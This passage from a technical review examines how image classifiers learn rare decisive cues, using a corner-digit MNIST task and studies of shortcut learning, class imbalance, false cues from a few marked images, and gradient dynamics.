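| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.48% |
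| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network learned the clothes almost perfectly beside a photograph and apparently not at all beside a digit, so how well it learns them depends on which other cues are present. In the last row the depths are close, and the standard deviation over four runs was 20 percentage points. Murali and colleagues report that, in this case, the network relied on different cues depending on its random starting weights.

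Because easy cues need few layers, one proposal is to watch the early layers during training to detect harmful shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) found that shallow layers encoded most of the spurious features. But deep layers also contributed to the problem, mainly by losing core features, so watching only the early layers could miss part of it.

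A network may still be able to learn a cue that it ignores in favor of an easier one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and others that joined an easy MNIST digit to a harder photograph of a car or truck. Using larger networks, adversarial training or combinations of several networks did not make the predictions depend on the photograph. The 2026 paper reports finding networks that do use the photograph by treating the strongest components of a network's weights as its most important features.

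### Size matters more than position

The corner digit is small and away from the centre, and either property could make it hard to learn. Fatima and colleagues tested both with their pasted objects. On an object's original background, shrinking it from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 27 percentage points. Moving the object from the centre to the top right corner lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at the larger size and 6.1 points at the smaller. Position mattered more for some other networks. For Hiera, a newer architecture, moving the small object to the corner lowered accuracy by 15 points.

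Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so these networks had seen few objects in corners. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images for every combination of size, position and background type. On random backgrounds, its accuracy for small objects was then 54.6% in the centre and 54.5% in the corner, and its accuracy for large objects was about 75% in both places. Balanced training data removed the effect of position but left a gap of about 21 points between small and large objects. However, they tested only one corner, and shrinking an object also removes detail needed to identify it. The corner-digit task does not require such detail.

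### How available is the corner digit?

Lim and colleagues provide the closest evidence on the size of the corner digit. They added a square patch to a corner of MNIST images and measured its availability by how closely the labels implied by the patch match the patterns a network learns fastest. Availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, and enlarging a small digit would probably have the same effect.

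The random position should be a modest obstacle for the convolutional network that Kim and colleagues used. Its shared filters can learn a small digit's appearance once and detect it in all four corners, whereas a fully connected network has to learn each corner separately.

The network also has to combine the corner with the central digit, but this is easier than it sounds. Suppose earlier layers have identified the central digit and detected whether a corner is filled. The last layer can then give 10 points to each class that fits the central digit, and add 1 point to all of classes 10 to 14 if a corner is filled or subtract 1 if the corners are empty:

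| Image | Score of class 3 | Score of class 13 | Score of class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 3, empty corners | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Central 3, filled corner | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Central 7, filled corner | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The correct class gets the highest score each time, although the corner's contribution to the scores never depends on the central digit. The classifier can therefore follow the rule without computing an exclusive-or, which Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature requires. This may help explain why the classifier learned the rule through ordinary training from so few decisive images.

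One variant moves images with a filled corner into the next existing class, from 0 to 1 and so on, and from 4 back to 0. The network cannot learn this rule by adding the two cues' separate contributions to each class score. A filled corner would have to add more to the score of class 1 than to that of class 0, more to class 2 than to class 1, and so on, but also more to class 0 than to class 4. No set of numbers can meet all these conditions, so the network would need to combine the two cues nonlinearly.

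*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to compare a rule's difficulty with its benefit. It treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule takes more bits to describe but may save bits when describing the labels. A learner should adopt the rule only when it saves more bits than its description adds. In the corner-digit training set, knowing the central digits saves about 167,000 bits and adding the corner rule saves about 2,000 more, so the network should learn the corner rule only if describing it takes fewer than about 2,000 bits. A training set ten times as large, with the same class proportions, would raise the corner rule's saving to about 20,000 bits without making the rule more complex. Nobody has measured how many bits the rule takes to describe in a real network, so the comparison is only a guide.

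### Why these results do not settle the case of a rarely decisive cue

Hermann and colleagues used equally common classes, and both features were informative in every example. A network that had learned one feature gained little from the other. The corner digit, by contrast, provides information that the central digit lacks, but only when the central digit is 4 or lower, and it changes the label in very few training images.

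A single predictivity figure cannot describe such a cue. If every training image of 5 to 9 has a corner digit, a classifier that uses only the corners can label about 20% of the training images correctly by guessing among five classes. Using only the central digit raises accuracy to 99.5%, and using both raises it to 100%. The 20% comes from the misleading correlation between corner digits and classes 5 to 9, and does not measure the corner digit's role in separating class 3 from class 13.

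The experiments on competing cues also do not show what happens when a network needs both cues. In most of them, a network could have ignored the more available cue without losing accuracy, but a network that ignores the corner in the corner-digit task will fail on every rare class.

### Predictions for changes to the corner digit

The table lists predictions, which no published experiment appears to have tested on this task. All of them assume that the numbers of training images stay the same.

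| Change to the task | Predicted effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the corner digit without covering the central one | Easier | The cue fills more pixels |
| Replace the small digit with a solid white square | Easier | The cue looks the same every time |
| Always use the same corner | Easier for a fully connected network, little change for a convolutional one | A convolutional network already shares its filters across positions |
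| Add bright specks to the corners of all images | Harder | Bright pixels no longer reveal a digit |
| Let only even small digits change the label | Harder | The network has to identify the small digit |
| Move images into existing classes instead of new ones | Harder | The network has to combine the cues nonlinearly |

The first prediction has the strongest support, because several studies found that size affects availability. The last prediction follows from the arithmetic of the scores, but a network with enough hidden units may learn the nonlinear version almost as easily.

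Networks already do well on the rare classes after ordinary training, so making the cue easier to learn can improve their accuracy only a little unless the tester also reduces the number of rare images.

Hermann and Lampinen's work suggests a check that takes little compute and can be run before training the network. The tester can pass each version of the images through an untrained network and measure how well a linear classifier detects the decisive cue in the network's representation. If networks later learn the cue best in the versions where it was easiest to detect, availability is a plausible explanation. The check would not cover the last change in the table, which keeps the cue's appearance the same and alters only how the network must combine it with the central digit.

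## How rarity changes what is learned

A large, bright cue may still determine the label in only a few training images. In the corner-digit task, only about 50 images of each rare class show that a filled corner matters. This scarcity can cause several problems, not all of which affect the corner digit.

### Irrelevant features that match by chance

When a class has few training examples, an irrelevant feature can happen to be the same in all of them. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate how often this happens. They imagine a rare class with n examples and a feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the class. The feature is 1 in all n examples with probability (1/2)^n, and 0 in all of them with the same probability. The chance of a perfect match is therefore

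2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n).

Each additional example halves the probability that a given feature matches by chance. This probability is 1/16 with 5 examples and about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 50. But an image has many features, and any of them could match. If the features are independent, the expected number of matches is the number of features times 2^(1−n), where n is the number of examples.

| Examples of the rare class | Probability for one feature | Expected matches among 100 features | Expected matches among 1 million features |
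|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25% | 6.25 | 62,500 |
| 10 | 0.195% | 0.2 | 1,950 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.0002 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

With 5 examples and 100 features, at least one feature will almost certainly (99.8%) have the same value in every example. With 50 examples, this practically never happens, but near matches still occur. Among 100,000 independent features, about two would have the same value in at least 40 of the 50 examples. Real image features are seldom independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. The effective number of features is therefore smaller than the number of pixels.

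Examples of the common class can show that a feature matches the rare class only by chance. A feature that happens to be 1 in all 5 rare examples will also be 1 in about half of 500 common ones, so it separates the classes badly. Hackstein and Bender note that this check fails for features that rarely occur in the common class, such as a copyright tag. It can also fail when a network combines features. Among 144 independent features, nine should by chance have the same value in all 5 rare examples. Only 1 in 512 common examples would have all nine of those values, so a rule built from them would fit the training data almost perfectly but fail on new images of the rare class.

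This argument applies to the corner-digit task, where the position of the small digit is irrelevant by design. If class 13 had only 5 training images, there would be a 77% chance that the small digit never appeared in at least one of the four corners. A network might then fail to recognise class 13 when the small digit is in that corner, unless it learned from the other classes that the digit's corner doesn't matter. With 50 images, that chance falls to about 2 in a million. Chance matches are therefore unlikely to explain many errors in the original task, but they could matter in a version with 5 images per rare class.

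### Reweighting compared with corrected images

Hackstein and Bender also tested how adding common examples affects reliance on a misleading cue. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and selected images so that a hospital cue appeared in 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common class. They kept 100 rare images and increased the number of common ones from 100 to 3,000. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue was lowest with 100 common images. It rose with moderate numbers, then fell at 3,000. They attribute the drop to the severe imbalance.

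The experiment shows what happens once a strong misleading correlation exists, but it does not show that rarity creates one. The probability that an independent feature would have the same value in at least 90 of 100 rare images is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Common remedies for imbalance change how much each example counts. Balanced batches contain equal numbers of each class, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Hackstein and Bender argue that these methods push the network towards the right labels without showing it which features should produce them. They compared both with a method that corrects the network's use of features:

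1. Train a classifier on the imbalanced data.
2. Edit 1,000 images just enough to change the classifier's prediction.
3. Ask a teacher for the correct label of each edited image. If the correct label has not changed, the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature.
4. Continue training on the original and edited images, using the teacher's labels.

The table gives F1 scores when there are 30 common images for every rare one. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 100. The first two tasks use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

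| Task | Rare images | Cross-entropy | Balanced batches | Focal loss | Corrected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 100 | 74.9 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| Male or female | 100 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Tissue images | 100 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling or not | 200 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Male or female | 200 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Tissue images | 200 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

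With 100 rare images, the corrected images beat the better of the two reweighting methods by 2.1 to 7.1 points. With 200, the advantage was at most 1.4 points. This fits the idea that false cues matter most when examples are scarce. But the chance that an independent feature matches perfectly, 2^(1−n), is already negligible at n = 100, so such matches cannot be the cause. Near matches, or features that really correlate with the class in these photographs, are more plausible causes.

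The comparison also favours the corrected images in one respect. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a classifier trained on better data. The method therefore used 1,000 extra labelled images and drew indirectly on a larger dataset. Some of the gain may come from this extra information, regardless of which features the edits changed.

For the corner-digit task, the label rule can serve as the teacher. However, adding small digits to plain 3s and labelling them 13 would produce more images in which the small digit decides the label, making the cue less rare.

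### A few images can teach a false cue

Yang and colleagues tested how few examples are enough to teach a network a particular false cue. They used seven patterns. Three were small local marks, and three were random noise over the whole image, with maximum strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on a scale where white is 1. The seventh resembled a handwritten 1, and they added it to images of 0. They called the class that received the pattern the target class.

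The researchers measured what a network had learned by adding the pattern to test images and counting how often the target class's probability rose by more than 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 on MNIST. In some cases, a single training image with the pattern among 60,000 clearly increased this count, and with the strongest noise, three were enough on every dataset. Networks also learned the pattern shaped like a 1, although it resembled a core feature of another class.

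Accuracy on marked images from other classes was already lower without any marked training images, because strong noise makes an image harder to recognise. It began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks on MNIST, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the false cue.

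The effect also appeared with natural backgrounds. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and by context, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training set, then put back ten photographs of a single object in that context. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to misclassify other objects in that context as that object.

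These results apply only by analogy to the corner digit, which also appears in classes 5 to 9. But they imply that if a network readily learns a useful cue from a few images, it will also learn a false one, since the training data may contain no evidence that distinguishes the two.

Remedies for false cues may also suppress useful rare ones. Yang and colleagues reduced the effect of false cues by adding noise to the training images and by using weight decay, which penalises large weights, but neither method removed it completely. In their analysis of a simplified linear model, weight decay suppresses features that appear in only a few training examples. Useful rare cues also appear in only a few examples, so a tester should check whether the remedy lowers accuracy on the rare classes. The tester could also add a false mark to 50 images of class 7 and compare how much weight decay reduces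 the classifier's use of the mark and of a useful rare cue.

### Features that common classes do not require

A network can learn a rare class partly by reusing features from common classes, provided it has learned those features. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) tested when this happens in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, using images made from CIFAR-10 photographs.

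In one experiment, five common classes had 5,000 images each and five rare classes had 10 each. In the common classes, the left half of each image showed the labeled object, and the right half came from a random photograph. In the rare classes, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label. The common images thus included thousands of right halves that the network could have learned from, but supervised training, which uses the labels, did not encourage this because those halves were unrelated to the labels.

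They compared this with self-supervised training, which uses no labels. They used SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the copies similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. After training, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its representations, using 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on the five rare classes |
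|---|---|
| With labels, on the 50 rare images only | 36.5% |
| With labels, on all images | 44.3% |
| Without labels, on all images | 70.1% |

The 36.5% was about the same as for a network with random weights, so the network had learned almost nothing useful from the 50 rare images alone. Adding the common classes helped the supervised network a little and the self-supervised network a great deal. Maps of the networks' activity were consistent with this, since the supervised network responded mostly to the left halves and the self-supervised network responded to both halves.

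Liu and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple linear network. Two common classes differ along one direction, e₁, and both vary along a second direction, e₂, which does not distinguish them. The rare class lies along e₂. With few enough rare examples, a network trained with supervision learns e₁ and a direction that fits the noise in those examples, but almost nothing of e₂. A self-supervised network learns both e₁ and e₂ because the common examples vary along both.

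The experiment measures what a representation contains rather than how well a network classifies rare images when few of them are labelled. The final linear classifier received 25,000 labelled examples, 500 times as many as the network had during training.

For the corner digit, the result suggests that a misleading correlation could help the network by teaching it a feature that it later needs for classes 10 to 14. If most images of 5 to 9 have a small digit, a filled corner correlates with those classes, so detecting it helps the network classify them even in supervised training. If only 1% of those images have a small digit, the correlation disappears and detecting a filled corner no longer helps. A tester could vary this share and measure how easily a linear classifier detects a filled corner in the representation. The difference may be small, because bright pixels on a black background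 are easy to detect anyway.

Self-supervised training would not automatically solve the problem. The altered copies of images used in this training often include random crops, and a crop that cuts off the small digit would train the network to ignore that digit.

#### Features that indicate only some classes

Sometimes a network learns a feature from the common class that helps only with that class. Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, call reliance on such features class-feature bias. Their formal definition covers a feature that changes the probability of one group of classes but not of another.

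The corner digit fits this definition only if about 1% of the images of 5 to 9 have a filled corner. At that share, observing a filled corner doesn't change the probability of class 7, but at higher shares it raises it. The definition also has a problem when there are only two classes, which is the case the study focuses on. Their probabilities add up to 1, so a feature that changes one must change the other.

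In their toy example, one feature indicates either class equally well. The other is always near 5 in the negative class but can be near 0 or 5 in the positive class, so a value near 0 indicates a positive example, while a value near 5 leaves the class uncertain. When positive examples fell from 50% to 10% of the training set, the size of a linear classifier's weight on the second feature rose from 0.514 to 0.749, after scaling the two weights to a combined length of 1.

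Zuo and colleagues conclude that imbalance increased the classifier's reliance on the one-sided feature. But the second classifier recognised only 0.1% of the positive training examples and labelled nearly everything negative. Its weights are weak evidence of which feature determined its predictions, because the predictions hardly varied.

They also trained networks on 100 images of retinas. When the share of positive images fell from 50% to 25%, the F1 score averaged over the two classes fell from 0.621 to 0.568. Adding a penalty for unequal losses on the two classes, with more weight on the class with the higher loss, raised these scores to 0.633 and 0.604. The larger gain on imbalanced data fits their explanation, but it could also come from giving the rare class more weight. The gains were about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The study's distinction between kinds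 of features is useful for the corner-digit task, but the study provides little direct evidence about that task.

### When the common examples stop producing gradient

A network may fit most of its training data with a shortcut, but the remaining examples can change what it learns. The loss gradients of examples that fit the shortcut soon fall close to zero. Examples that contradict it still have a high loss, so they continue to move the weights in another direction.

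Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied this by training networks on 16,384 sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. The correct label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training sequences in which the two agreed, then tested the networks on 2,048 sequences in which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

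The networks were small transformers, whose attention heads determine which items in a sequence the network combines. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which the network classified every test sequence correctly at some point in training.

| Network | Shortcut correct in 50% of training sequences | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
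| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut made the two-layer networks more likely to succeed. At 90%, these networks typically learned the shortcut first and misclassified almost every exception. Many later learned the correct rule as well, sometimes after thousands of passes through the data. The one-layer networks usually kept using the shortcut.

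Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut must first become saturated, meaning that almost no loss remains on the examples it explains. The exceptions then provide most of the gradient, which a network with enough layers can use to build the correct rule. Their measurements fit part of this account. At 90%, the gradient from the exceptions was 8.8 times as large as that from the other examples in networks with one layer and one head, and 16.8 times in networks with two of each.

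A ratio near 9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because examples that agree with the shortcut outnumber exceptions nine to one. If each exception pulls nine times as hard in the opposite direction, the total pulls cancel, as one would expect in a network stuck with the shortcut. The one-layer networks were stuck, so large gradients from exceptions do not guarantee progress. The ratio above 9 in the two-layer networks is more suggestive, but it varied widely between runs, and the researchers did not intervene on the gradients to test whether they caused the change.

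The shortcut and the correct rule both require the network to tell odd numbers from even ones, so another possible explanation is that learning the shortcut teaches this skill, which the network then reuses for the sum. When the shortcut is correct only half the time, training does not reward learning the simpler skill first. The heads that implemented the shortcut already encoded whether numbers were odd or even, which is compatible with this explanation.

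The result also depends on the task and what counts as success. With integers from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs even when the shortcut was uninformative. In a three-class version based on the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, more than any two-layer network. The success rates include networks that later lost the rule. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100% at the 90% setting, but only six kept the correct rule.

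The imbalance in this experiment is between examples that agree and disagree with a shortcut, while the two labels stay about equally common. In the corner-digit task, the classes are imbalanced. The experiment is therefore only an analogy for that task, and it gives no reason to expect that making classes 10 to 14 rarer would help.

### Learning the rule or memorising the exceptions

A network can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that this is what usually happens. Once a shortcut fits the majority, the network overfits the minority examples instead of learning the core feature. When they trained a network to detect toxic online comments, the gradient from the majority quickly vanished, while the gradient from the minority started high and then decayed.

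This pattern is compatible with both accounts, since learning the rule and memorising the exceptions both eventually lower the loss on those exceptions. Only testing on new examples can show which happened. In the Li study, the network labelled 91.4% of ordinary test comments correctly, but only 35.7% in the minority group where it did worst.

A generative classifier of the same size reached 61.4% on its worst group, although its ordinary accuracy was only 79.8%. It learns what inputs of each class look like and chooses the class under which a new input is most likely. Because it models the whole input, its gradients did not vanish for either group. In the corner-digit task, a generative classifier could learn from 5,000 plain 3s that class 3 has empty corners. A filled corner would then count against class 3 even before the classifier had learned much about class 13.

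Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, analyse the choice between learning and memorising as a race. In their model, each image contains one useful feature of strength 1 and a patch of random noise of strength σ, which is different in every image. The network can classify a training image by either. Let n be the number of training images and ρ the share that contain a particular feature. Apart from a common factor, the times needed are about

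time to learn the feature ≈ 1/ρ

time to memorise an image by its noise ≈ n/σ^q,

where q, at least 3 here, describes how sharply the network's units respond to stronger inputs. The network learns the feature first if nρ is much larger than σ^q. Since nρ is the number of images that contain the feature, the threshold depends on the count and not on the imbalance ratio. If the noise is three times as strong as the feature and q is 3, the threshold is around 27 images, ignoring constants. The network learns features that occur in far more images than that and memorises the images whose features occur in far fewer.

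The number is only an illustration, because the theory does not cover the corner-digit task. The theory assumes that each input has far more dimensions than the square of the number of training images, which makes memorisation easy, but a corner-digit image has 784 pixels and the training set has about 50,000 images. It also assumes that each image contains a feature sufficient for its label, whereas class 13 requires both the central digit and the corner.

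The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks in their task learned a general way to label the rare images before they could memorise the training examples. Their ordinary networks labelled most of the rare test images correctly, which a network that had only memorised the rare training images would have failed to do.

### How the gradients change in the corner-digit task

The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss show how a network could learn the corner rule despite the many irrelevant corner digits. Suppose an internal unit is 1 when a corner is filled and 0 otherwise, and a separate weight connects it to each class's score. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the weight for class c is the total predicted probability of class c over all images with a filled corner, minus the number of those images that belong to class c. If the derivative is negative, training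 will increase the weight.

We assume every training image of 5 to 9 has a corner digit, so 25,250 images have one. Before training, the network gives each of the 15 classes a probability of about 1/15. Later, it recognises the central digits but still ignores the corners, so it gives an image with a central 3 a probability of 1/101 for class 13. The table shows the derivative at both stages.

| Class | Before training | After learning the central digits |
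|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25,250/15 − 0 = 1,683 | 50 × 100/101 = 49.5 |
| 7 | 25,250/15 − 5,000 = −3,317 | 0 |
| 13 | 25,250/15 − 50 = 1,633 | 50/101 − 50 = −49.5 |

The network first learns a misleading correlation. Most images with a filled corner belong to classes 5 to 9, so training lowers the score of class 13 when a corner is filled. Once the network has learned the central digits, the 25,000 images of classes 5 to 9 have almost no loss and no longer affect how it uses the corner, so the 50 images of class 13 then raise the score of class 13 and lower that of class 3 when a corner is filled.

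This is the same loss of gradient that Chou and Hoang describe, but here it follows from the label rule and the class sizes. It also explains why learning can still happen despite 100 irrelevant appearances for every decisive one. The irrelevant appearances interfere with learning mostly early in training, while the network's predictions for the central digits are still uncertain.

The later pull is weak. For class 13, it is about 1/33 as strong as the initial push in the wrong direction, and it would be about ten times weaker still with 5 rare images instead of 50. Kim and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, which partly compensates for weak gradients. Their networks also processed each of the 50 images in a rare class 20 times, for 1,000 presentations per class.

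The calculation is simplified, because a real network learns its features and weights together and may never have a single unit for a filled corner. If the result still holds for a real network, accuracy on classes 10 to 14 should stay low until the network recognises most central digits, and then rise. A tester can check this by recording accuracy during training. If accuracy on these classes rises for the training images but not for new ones, the network is memorising the rare images instead of learning the rule.
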